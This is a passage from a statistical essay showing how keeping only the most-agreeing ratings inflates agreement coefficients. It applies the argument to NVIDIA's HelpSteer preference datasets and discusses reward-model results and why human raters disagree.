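Before the exclusion, observed and expected disagreement were both 9.33, so alpha was 0. The exclusion removed 84% of the observed disagreement but hardly changed the expected disagreement, because the remaining comparisons still cover the whole scale. Alpha is now above the 0.800 that Krippendorff required for reliable data, even though the ratings are random.

With five raters, the rule does not drop any comparisons. The scale has a negative and a positive side, so at least three of the five ratings must fall on the same side, and three ratings on one side can't differ by more than two. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 outcomes, and the smallest spread among any three of the five ratings is

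- 0 in 1,656 outcomes. A given value appears three, four or five times in 250 + 25 + 1 = 276 outcomes, and there are six values.
- 2 in 2,340 outcomes. In 2,160 of these, the raters split three to two and the three include both ends of their side, such as 1 and 3. In the other 180, four ratings are on one side, two at each end of it.
- 1 in the remaining 3,780.

If the developer breaks ties by keeping three ratings on the same side, the observed disagreement among the closest three is 1.034. This rule leaves some ties, such as whether to keep 1, 2, 2 or 2, 2, 3 from the ratings 1, 2, 2 and 3. Depending on how the developer breaks these remaining ties, expected disagreement is between 8.9 and 9.6, and alpha is 0.88 or 0.89. If the developer instead chooses ratings on opposite sides whenever there is a tie, alpha is still about 0.88.

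The next table shows the results of applying the same rule to random ratings with three, four or five raters per comparison. The last column reduces each kept rating to a choice between the two responses.

| Random raters per comparison | Comparisons left | Alpha for strength | Alpha for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.85–0.86 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.88–0.89 | 1 |

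Collecting more judgments makes the reported figure more misleading here, though it normally makes data more trustworthy, because the developer has more judgments to choose from. It also removes the low retention rate that might have alerted a reader.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also excludes comparisons whose average rating rounds to zero. With three random raters, these are exactly the six outcomes that mix -1 and 1. The other 54 are all the outcomes in which the three raters choose the same side of the scale. After the exclusions, completely random ratings therefore have exactly the same distribution as ratings from the earlier example, where raters always agree on direction and choose only the strength at random. Alpha is 0.86 in both cases.

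### Held-out judgments that came too late

Holding out a judgment helps only if the developer does it before the selection. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reproducible than weak ones. When they compared judgments with the combined label formed from those same judgments, agreement was 100% at every strength. They set this result aside because the label was not independent of the judgments.

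In their main test, they withheld one judgment at a time and looked at comparisons where all the other judgments favored the same response. When those other judgments had an average strength between 1 and 1.5, the withheld judgment favored the same response 96.35% of the time. When the average was above 1.5, it did so in all 3,929 cases.

But HelpSteer3's developers had applied the closest-three rule before publishing the data. The reported counts fit this exactly, corresponding to 2,349 unanimous comparisons with three judgments each and 118 comparisons split two to one. Under the rule, a rater can dissent only if the three ratings are -1, -1 and 1, or 1, 1 and -1, because any other disagreement about direction gives a spread of at least three. So when the other two ratings average more than 1.5, the published data can't contain a dissenting judgment.

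The 100% therefore follows from the rule, and random ratings would produce it too. With three random raters, the withheld judgment would match 90% of the time in the low group and 100% of the time above it, so agreement would still rise with preference strength. Strong preferences may well be more reproducible, as the memory study suggests, but this test can't establish that without the judgments that the developers removed.

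### Choosing raters instead of judgments

Choosing whole raters by their agreement also rewards luck, but much less if the raters have many comparisons in common. Suppose ten people flip coins on the same N comparisons, and the developer calculates alpha for each of the 45 possible pairs and keeps the best pair. For a single pair, alpha is close to 2p - 1, with p for percent agreement, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√N. The highest of 45 such figures is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, so

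expected alpha of the best pair ≈ 2.2 / √N.

| Shared comparisons | Alpha of the best pair |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

Keeping the best three raters instead of the best two lowers the expected figure on 50 comparisons to about 0.2, because three raters are less likely than two to all agree unusually often by chance.

A related problem arises with questionnaires. Psychologists often drop questions whose answers correlate poorly with the rest, then report Cronbach's alpha (a different coefficient from Krippendorff's), which measures how consistently the remaining questions work together. *Alpha Inflation?* (Kopalle and Lehmann, 1997) found in simulations that dropping questions this way can raise Cronbach's alpha substantially, and that the increase is larger with smaller samples and when fewer of the original questions remain. The coin flippers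 show the same pattern if raters are treated as questions and comparisons as respondents.

Pairs selected for high agreement will usually agree less on new comparisons, because part of their measured agreement was chance. The coin flippers with an alpha of 0.31 would average 0. Real raters would fall only part of the way back to the average, since some pairs really do agree more than others. Suppose the pairs' true alphas have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 comparisons per pair, chance error has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so only 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.13²), or nearly 40%, of a pair's measured lead over the average would be expected to reflect a true difference. A pair with a measured alpha of 0.72 would then be expected to get about 0.56 on new comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, more than 90% of the lead would be expected to remain.

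This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly related and someone selects extreme values of one of them, whether these are heights or agreement figures. Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) described it for height. The adult children of unusually tall or short parents differed from the average by only two thirds as much as their parents did. Galton's table also shows that the parents of unusually tall people were closer to the average than those people were. He thought regression occurred because children also inherit from more distant ancestors, who are average as a group, but this can't explain why the parents were closer to the average too.

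### Why more comparisons help in only one case

When a developer chooses which judgments to keep within each comparison, collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the inflation, because the selection favors matches in every comparison. Alpha for three random raters on the graded scale is about 0.83 with either 1,000 or a million comparisons, and the larger dataset only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. More comparisons do help when the developer chooses whole raters, because each rater's luck averages out. Two coin flippers may match on 33 of 50 comparisons, but hardly ever on 660 of 1,000.

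Dropping comparisons that raters disagree on has the same problem. The developer makes a separate decision about each comparison, so the bias doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

Collecting many more judgments per comparison doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 1,000 people flip coins on each comparison and the developer keeps the 600 answers that agree most. There will be roughly 500 answers of each kind, so the kept set has about 500 of one and 100 of the other. Two answers picked at random from this set match 72% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.44.

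Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed with Vul and colleagues that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. For preference data, this explanation fits the choice of raters well, since the inflation shrinks as raters share more comparisons, but it doesn't fit the choice of judgments within comparisons, where the inflation remains however large the sample is.

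When a project selects raters by their agreement, how much chance raises the result depends on how many comparisons each rater shares with others, which can be few even in a very large dataset. A project might hire thousands of pairs of people, give each pair its own batch of 20 comparisons, and keep only batches with at least 14 matches, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.4. If everyone flips coins, about 6% of the batches pass. Agreement in those batches averages 72%, nearly the same as among the InstructGPT raters, and alpha is about 0.45. Hiring more pairs would produce more such batches but would not lower their alpha. Longer batches would help, because coin flippers would rarely match on at least 70% of 200 comparisons.

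### What random data can and can't show about real data

Real raters do read the responses, and their judgments contain a good deal of signal. But if a filtering rule gives random ratings an alpha of 0.88, then an alpha of 0.88 after applying that rule is not evidence that the ratings were better than random. It isn't evidence that they were random either, since careful raters could get the same figure.

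Suppose five raters each independently have an 84% chance of picking the response that most people prefer, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.46. Keeping the closest three judgments on each item raises alpha to 1, just as it does for coin flips. But the combined label from these raters matches the majority preference 97% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Alpha reflects this difference before filtering, when it is 0.46 for the raters and 0 for coin flips, but not after.

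When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels in the brain-imaging experiment using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original selection had exaggerated a real result for object type and produced the entire result for the task, though both had looked equally convincing before the correction. The researchers found at least one such non-independent analysis in 57 of 134 fMRI papers published in leading journals in 2008, but did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

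Specialists disagree about whether inflated estimates from circular analysis have any use. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, five researchers from different sides of the debate, answered the question themselves. All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that anyone who presents them should label them clearly. Thomas Nichols, a statistician, would still publish them with such a label, and noted that the bias shrinks toward zero as the true effect grows. Edward Vul replied that they are inflated to an unknown degree and can only mislead.

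Nichols's point holds for agreement between raters, because if raters already agree almost perfectly, filtering can't raise alpha much and the bias is small. But this gives little help to a reader who sees only the filtered figure, since they don't know how well the raters agreed before filtering. Vul also observed that selected data make the spread of measurements look too small. This is a particular problem for alpha, because observed disagreement measures the spread within comparisons.

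Readers who know how many people judged each comparison can recover some of the missing information from the retention rate. With exactly three raters, the graded-scale rule would keep 28% of comparisons if the ratings were random, so a retention rate of 90% means the raters agreed far more than they would have by chance. With five raters, the rule would keep every comparison even if the ratings were random, so readers learn nothing about agreement from a retention rate of 100%. For more complicated designs, a developer can apply the same rule to shuffled judgments and calculate the resulting alpha and retention rate.

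## The HelpSteer datasets before and after filtering

Three of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-documented case of filtering by agreement, because the papers on two of them give agreement figures for before and after filtering.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | How helpful one response is, from 0 to 4 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
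| HelpSteer2-Preference | Which of two responses is better, from -3 to 3 | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same | Not given | 0.890 |

These kappas weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the scores. *HelpSteer2* says it used kappa rather than alpha because few of its roughly 1,000 raters had scored the same responses. That is a reason to use alpha, but the two coefficients should be nearly equal in a project like this.

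### How HelpSteer2 reached 0.706

Raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three raters scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Responses had an average of 3.41 raters, so about one in five needed the two extra raters.

Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection and 0.706 after a set of changes:

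- NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions.
- They kept only the three ratings that agreed most.
- At least two people reviewed every annotation, in addition to automated checks.
- They removed the work of raters whom Scale AI considered untrustworthy or who consistently agreed little with others.

Clearer guidelines can make new raters agree more on new responses. Keeping only the closest three ratings raises kappa even if no one rates better, and removing raters for low agreement may raise it in both ways. *HelpSteer2* reports no kappa between these steps, so their effects can't be separated. In its slides on *HelpSteer2*, the team attributes the entire rise to work on the guidelines and lists the removal of outlying ratings as a later step. That can be right only if keeping the closest three ratings left kappa unchanged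 at 0.706, which is hard to believe.

NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations over the whole project. Going from an average of 3.41 ratings per response to three removes 12% of the ratings, and a final filter removed about 10% of the samples. If the 3.41 counts everything that raters submitted, these two steps together removed only about a fifth of the annotations. Most of the exclusions must then have come from the reviews and the removal of raters, for which the paper gives no separate numbers.

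### A filter on helpfulness alone

The final filter is much easier to analyze because it didn't change the raters, the instructions or the remaining ratings. NVIDIA dropped both responses to a prompt if the helpfulness ratings for either one still differed by more than two points, as in the slides' example of 1, 2 and 4.

This filter should not have removed any responses. Responses whose first three ratings differed widely were supposed to get two more. Among five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, the closest three can't differ by more than two points. If they did, the lowest and highest ratings would be at least six points apart. The dropped responses must therefore have had fewer than five usable ratings, or the team must have chosen the three raters by something other than their helpfulness scores for that response.

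The filter used only helpfulness, but the paper reports kappa for all five attributes before and after filtering. The table also shows how much disagreement the filter removed, measured as 1 minus kappa, which is the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For helpfulness, this ratio fell 29%, from 0.294 to 0.209.

| Attribute | Kappa before | Kappa after | Rise | Disagreement removed | Correlation with helpfulness | Predicted removal |
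|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 29% | 1 | – |
| Correctness | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 27% | 0.94 | 26% |
| Coherence | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 7% | 0.50 | 7% |
| Complexity | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 2% | 0.18 | 1% |
| Verbosity | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 3% | 0.06 | 0% |

The prediction in the last column assumes that the filter selected only on helpfulness. For two raters who scored the same response, let r be the correlation between their difference on helpfulness and their difference on another attribute, such as coherence. Differences on helpfulness then account for a share r² of the squared differences on coherence. If the filter removes 29% of the disagreement on helpfulness, it also removes about 29% of that share and leaves the unrelated remainder unchanged. Disagreement on coherence should therefore fall by r² × 29%.

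NVIDIA did not publish correlations between raters' differences, so the table uses correlations between the scores themselves, taken from the filtered data. This substitute could be poor, and four attributes are few, but the predictions are close.

The filter mostly removed responses whose helpfulness or correctness raters disagreed about, rather than careless work. Someone who clicks through the form without reading rates all five attributes badly, so removing that person's ratings should noticeably raise agreement on verbosity and complexity too. But kappa for those two attributes rose by only about 0.01.

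The differences between raters may have been luck, but a rater who overlooks a factual error will also misjudge correctness and helpfulness while still seeing how long the response is. Raters who disagree about what helps a user could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, 0.791 measures agreement on responses that NVIDIA kept because raters had already agreed on their helpfulness. That selection would not raise agreement among new raters scoring a new batch of responses.

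The earlier rise to 0.706 looks different. Disagreement fell by 45% for helpfulness, 46% for correctness, 26% for coherence, 17% for complexity and 29% for verbosity. Selection on helpfulness alone would have lowered disagreement by only 1% or 2% for complexity and by almost nothing for verbosity. At least one of those changes improved agreement on all five attributes. Clearer guidelines are a plausible cause, but removing raters who disagreed with others about everything, or choosing the closest three ratings by all five attributes together, would also have this effect.

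### HelpSteer2-Preference

After scoring the two responses to a prompt, the same raters rated their preference between them on the scale from -3 to 3. In the paper on these preferences, Wang and colleagues report kappa at each stage of filtering. They removed 10% of the comparisons, and the starting number in the table is estimated from that percentage.

| Stage | Comparisons | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
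| All preferences | About 10,100 | 0.489 |
| Closest three kept, spreads above two dropped | 9,125 | 0.843 |
| Averages that round to zero dropped | 7,118 | 0.878 |

The rise from 0.489 to 0.843 is due entirely to selection, not to clearer guidelines or better raters, because both figures come from the same set of answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is "an effective way to improve agreement", but it raises the coefficient without changing how well the raters agreed.

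Their example shows how the filter works. Four people rate a comparison -3, -1, 2 and 3, so two prefer each response. The squared differences between the six pairs of ratings are 4, 25, 36, 9, 16 and 1. Their average is 15.2, well above the 9.33 expected from ratings picked at random. The closest three ratings, -1, 2 and 3, have a spread of four, so the filter removes the comparison and this disagreement no longer counts toward kappa.

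Now suppose that a fifth person had rated this comparison. Any answer on the scale would have kept it in the dataset.

| Fifth rating | Closest three | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | -3, -3, -1 | -2, first response better |
| -2 | -3, -2, -1 | -2, first response better |
| -1 | -3, -1, -1 | -2, first response better |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, second response better |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, second response better |
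| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 3, second response much better |

With the other four raters evenly split, the fifth would have decided the label alone. Yet the three ratings left after filtering would all have favored the same response and counted toward kappa as good agreement.

Averages round to zero when the three kept ratings mix -1 and 1, as in -1, -1 and 1. Dropping these comparisons raises kappa because it removes every remaining case in which the three kept ratings disagree about direction. It also removes comparisons from the middle of the scale, so two ratings drawn at random from the rest are further apart on average, which raises expected disagreement and therefore kappa.

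Three people answering at random would reach about 0.83 and 0.86 after the same two stages, so 0.843 and 0.878 alone are little evidence that these raters did better than chance. The raw figure of 0.489 already shows that they did much better. The loss of just 10% at the first stage is also stronger evidence of this than the filtered figures, because most comparisons had only three raters.

Wang and colleagues also compare the 0.878 for preferences with the 0.791 for helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, and take the higher value as a sign of "good reliability". Before filtering, the values were 0.489 for preferences and 0.465 for helpfulness. The gap grew from 0.024 to 0.087 after the team applied different filters to the two sets of ratings, so the larger gap is weak evidence that people agree more about preferences than about scores.

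### HelpSteer3-Preference

For the 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues again kept the closest three ratings and dropped comparisons with a spread above two. They also removed any comparison that at least one rater had marked as having no valid response. Neither the paper nor its appendices report kappa before these steps, and the description of the filter doesn't give the share of comparisons removed. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 0.890 kappa came from specialist raters and quality control, and how much came from the filtering.

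The paper's comparison with the previous release is also slightly wrong. It lists HelpSteer2-Preference with 9,125 comparisons and a kappa of 0.878, but that kappa covers only the 7,118 comparisons left after dropping those whose average rounds to zero. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps such comparisons in both its published data and its kappa, so the matching figure for the older dataset is 0.843, and the improvement was larger than the paper suggests.

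More than half of the rise in kappa, from 0.843 in HelpSteer2-Preference to 0.890 in HelpSteer3-Preference, comes from the labels being more spread out across the scale. The standard deviation of the combined labels rose from 1.72 to 1.95. The kept ratings also moved closer together. The average squared difference between two of them, estimated roughly from kappa and the published standard deviations, fell from about 1.04 to 0.90.

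The same effect explains why kappa is 0.857 for the multilingual part and 0.896 for the general part. The estimated squared difference is almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.93. The multilingual raters, who worked for a different company, gave more answers near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to express stronger preferences. If so, the training could have raised kappa without bringing any two raters' answers closer together.

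### Agreement among all the HelpSteer2 ratings

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, including those for comparisons that NVIDIA had dropped. Several members of the original HelpSteer2 team are coauthors, and the project released these ratings so that others could study the disagreements. Weighted kappa was 0.389 on about 12,000 pairs of responses, with nothing excluded for disagreement.

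This is lower than both 0.465 and 0.489, but it doesn't contradict either of them, because it measures something else. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each rater's helpfulness score for one response from the score for the other. They counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Agreement on such differences can be better or worse than agreement on the scores:

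- One rater scores two responses 4 and 3, and another scores them 2 and 1. They are two points apart on each response but have the same preference.
- One rater scores them 4 and 3, and another 3 and 4. They are only one point apart on each response but have opposite preferences.

Subtraction also removes agreement about prompts. If both models fail at a difficult request, raters will agree that both responses are unhelpful, which raises kappa for the scores but does not raise agreement about which response is better. Suppose 12% of the variance in scores comes from the prompts, 34% from differences between responses to the same prompt, and 54% from differences between raters. Kappa for the scores is then 0.46. The prompts cancel out in the subtraction, so kappa for the differences is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.54) = 0.39, which means the same raters, with the same errors, can produce both published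 values.

The direct preferences behind the 0.489 also differ because raters had to choose one of the two responses. Wang and colleagues found that the combined label still favored one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Subtracting the scores would count these pairs as ties.

Unfiltered agreement in HelpSteer2 also compares well with agreement in MultiPref, a similar dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. Zhang and colleagues computed a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref. The prompts and the form of the question differ, but NVIDIA's raters seem to have agreed at least reasonably well before filtering.

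### Whether the filters improve reward models

NVIDIA designed the filters to clean training labels, and they may well do that. The slides show five ratings: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average of all five is 0.8, but the three closest to each other give a label of 0, which is better if the 4 was a mistake.

In June 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 had the top score on RewardBench, 92.0%. RewardBench tests whether reward models give the better of two responses a higher score. A reward model built on the smaller Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. This comparison can't show how much the filters contributed, because the prompts, the responses and the number of raters also changed.

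Wang and colleagues report a more controlled test in an appendix to the HelpSteer2-Preference paper. They repeated their training with parts of the filtering switched off. Chat-Hard is the part of RewardBench that tests whether models can tell good answers from great ones.

| Training data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Comparisons with wide spreads left in | 92.7 | 84.2 |
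| Wide spreads left in and all ratings used | 92.3 | 82.2 |
| Both filters, 42 prompts removed | 93.3 | 85.3 |

The results support filtering, and the steady decline on Chat-Hard makes them more convincing, but the effects are small. The last row is from an unrelated check, in which the team removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench. This changed the score by 0.4 points, as much as using all ratings instead of the closest three. The paper gives one score per condition and doesn't estimate how much scores vary between training runs, so 0.4 points could easily be noise. The one-point difference from dropping the wide spreads is somewhat better evidence.

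The team also selected models on the same benchmark it used to score them. For each learning rate, it tested up to four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. All the models started from one trained on HelpSteer2's filtered helpfulness scores, so even those in the "unfiltered" rows benefited from some filtering. The later HelpSteer3-Preference paper stopped using RewardBench because its questions had flaws and the best models were close to the maximum score.

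Dropping comparisons whose average preference rounds to zero raised kappa from 0.843 to 0.878, but it probably made no difference to the best model. That model's training loss multiplies each comparison by the strength of the combined preference, from 1 to 3, so a comparison with a strength of zero would have added nothing to the loss even if it had stayed in the data.

In a related comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained smaller reward models either on combined labels or on each rater's answer separately. On HelpSteer2 comparisons where raters largely agreed, one type of model scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart after training on combined labels and 0.68 points apart after training on separate answers. These averages don't show which version was right more often.

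The kappa of 0.878 after filtering does not measure reliability, however much filtering helps with training. Removing mistakes can make the combined labels that a reward model learns from more accurate. But kappa is supposed to indicate how well other raters would reproduce the judgments, so the removed answers matter as much as the others. NVIDIA could train on the filtered labels and still report the unfiltered kappa of 0.489 as the agreement between its raters. To its credit, the team gives readers the unfiltered figures for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference, though not for HelpSteer3-Preference.

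The kappas after filtering don't predict reward model quality either. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on each part of HelpSteer3-Preference and tested them on two newer benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | Kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
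| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

On RM-Bench, the model trained on the part with the lowest kappa scored highest, and the model trained on the part with the highest kappa scored lowest. On JudgeBench, the code model scored highest instead. Differences in content probably matter most to these rankings. RM-Bench includes many pairs in which the worse response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and the multilingual raters favored long responses less than the other raters did. Preferred responses were 19% longer on average in the code part and 4% longer in the multilingual part.

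## Whether the excluded judgments are errors or real differences

The usual argument for filtering by agreement is that a rater who contradicts the others was probably careless, and careless judgments make reward models worse. This argument works well for some tasks. If four raters say a response multiplies two numbers correctly and a fifth says it doesn't, the fifth most likely made a mistake. The argument is weaker when raters compare two acceptable answers, because people who read both carefully may still prefer different ones.

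Dissent is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful raters rarely dissent. Suppose one judgment in ten is a coin flip and the rest are careful. Half of the coin flips, or 5% of all judgments, will go against the majority.

| Careful judgments that go against the majority | Careful dissent, share of all judgments | Careless dissent, share of all judgments | Share of dissent that is careless |
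|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 18% | 5% | 22% |

The top row resembles a question with a right answer, where most of the dissenting judgments are careless. In the bottom row, careful raters split 80 to 20, and a developer who drops all dissenting judgments discards more than three careful ones for every careless one.

Kraus and Kroll similarly treat disagreement as noise when raters count words in a document, and as information when raters draw on their own beliefs, for instance to identify sexist language, though they expect some errors in every task. In their own survey, people said whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. Six of the 86 participants failed an attention check, and alpha among the other 80 was only 0.21. If the check had three options like the other questions, a guesser would pass it a third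 of the time, so about three guessers probably remained, too few to explain such a low alpha. A better explanation is that the questions were hard, since Kraus and Kroll had chosen ones on which two automatic classifiers disagreed.

### Why raters prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They call preferences "diverging" when raters disagree about which response is better and at least one of them considers the difference significant. Preferences diverged in 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons and 39% of MultiPref comparisons. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 15% of comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 11% in MultiPref.

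These rates don't show whether the raters had different tastes. Four people with the same preferences who each make a mistake 10% of the time will still disagree on 34% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore read a sample of the diverging comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | What raters may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
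| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | When to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
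| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | How much an error matters, if they notice it | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a comparison can have several causes. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what the server does, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts contribute to more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error.

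They developed the categories on 100 comparisons from each dataset. Three of them then labeled 50 new comparisons from each. Alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets of causes, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Kappa, which counted only identical sets as agreement, was 0.59 and 0.58. This agreement is reasonable for a task with so many possible answers, although only the alpha for MultiPref reaches Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

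A more serious weakness is that Zhang and colleagues based the labels on their own analysis of the comparisons, so the labels are inferences about what the raters had in mind. In one MultiPref example, one response has 356 words and the other has 53. Verbosity is a plausible cause of the disagreement, but one of the raters may have skimmed the long response. The team also labeled only comparisons on which raters diverged. Responses may differ in length and format just as often when raters agree, in which case these differences would explain little. The 75% is best read as the share of disagreements with a plausible explanation other than carelessness. The last row of the table probably includes some real mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a factual error.

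Some critics of filtering assume instead that people usually give their best judgment. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes this assumption, and uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views can't all hold. The assumption may be true of most raters, but a developer needs to check it before relying on it, as with the assumption that dissenters are careless.

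### Asking the same rater twice

Having raters judge the same items twice can show whether their disagreements are errors or real differences. Raters will give the same answers again if they disagree because of stable tastes, but if the disagreements come from random slips, they will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other.

To make this exact for a two-way choice, let p be the probability that a particular rater picks response A on a particular comparison. If the rater judges it twice, independently, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 - p). Averaging over raters and comparing the result with the disagreement between two different raters gives

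disagreement between raters = disagreement with oneself + 2 × variance of p among raters.

The last term measures how much raters' tastes really differ, averaged over comparisons. The table applies the formula to four imaginary groups.

| Group | Disagreement with oneself | Disagreement between raters | Share due to instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips coins | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone has the same taste and slips 16% of the time | 27% | 27% | 100% |
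| 80% prefer detailed answers, 20% short ones, no slips | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| The same tastes, with slips 10% of the time | 18% | 38% | 47% |

The second and third groups have similar agreement rates, so an alpha based on one judgment per person would be nearly the same for both, even though error accounts for all of the dissent in the second group and none in the third.

Few projects collect the data needed for this calculation. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviewed the literature and found that language researchers rarely report how well raters agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does report it, but each participant judged responses to their own questions, so agreement between raters can't be calculated for comparison. It found that 32% of choices were inconsistent, but that figure includes switches from a preference to "about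 the same", so outright reversals may have been less common.

If raters remember their first answers, the two judgments aren't independent, and the calculation will exaggerate how much of the disagreement is real. Repeats should come days later or after many other comparisons. The developer should also swap the positions of the two responses in the repeat, because otherwise a rater who always picks the response shown first will look perfectly consistent.

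Careful raters can also give unstable answers. A person who finds two responses about equally good may choose A today and B next week, after reading both carefully each time. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF data often fail to capture genuine preferences, but it accepts that a choice someone makes in 75% of contexts can express a weak preference worth training on. It aims to distinguish such choices from answers with no preference behind them. Its best example of the latter comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which one rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

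Their estimate of how common such inconsistency is in PRISM is less convincing. They count 136 pairs of ratings as inconsistent because the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of those pairs had identical prompts and responses, and a rater may have good reason to score different responses differently. Even when the material is identical, a different score doesn't necessarily change which of two responses the rater prefers.

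### Filtering by a rater's own consistency

A filter based on self-consistency doesn't require a rater to agree with anyone else, so the two careful people in the earlier example who always prefer short answers would pass it.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested such a filter on the harm ratings in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. According to the Ghafouri paper's abstract, removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. The details in the appendix support smaller effects, and the paper's measure of inconsistency is questionable.

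No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure consistency directly. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But they deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. A rater who reads closely might give the five prompts in each theme scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would then have a ratio of at least 1. A rater who looks only at the topic, and gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30, would have a ratio of 0,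 the best possible value.

The reported effects also depend on how one reads the numbers:

- The 13 points (13.19, to be exact) are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. The mean of all raters lies midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half shifts it by about 6.6 points.
- In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, which is 11.3%. It changed for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half took part. The published 18.6% fits only the sum of the two, 28 of 150, but no filter removes both halves.

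Some verdicts would also change by chance from one group of five to another, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how often. Such changes are probably common here, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a few points can change the majority verdict.

Still, the filter would make the labels stricter, because raters with high ratios gave lower harm ratings (the correlation was -0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are too permissive. It's also possible that lenient raters distinguish more between mild and serious prompts on the same theme, in which case the filter removes a careful minority. To settle this, the same raters would have to rate identical prompts more than once. The paper also leaves open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

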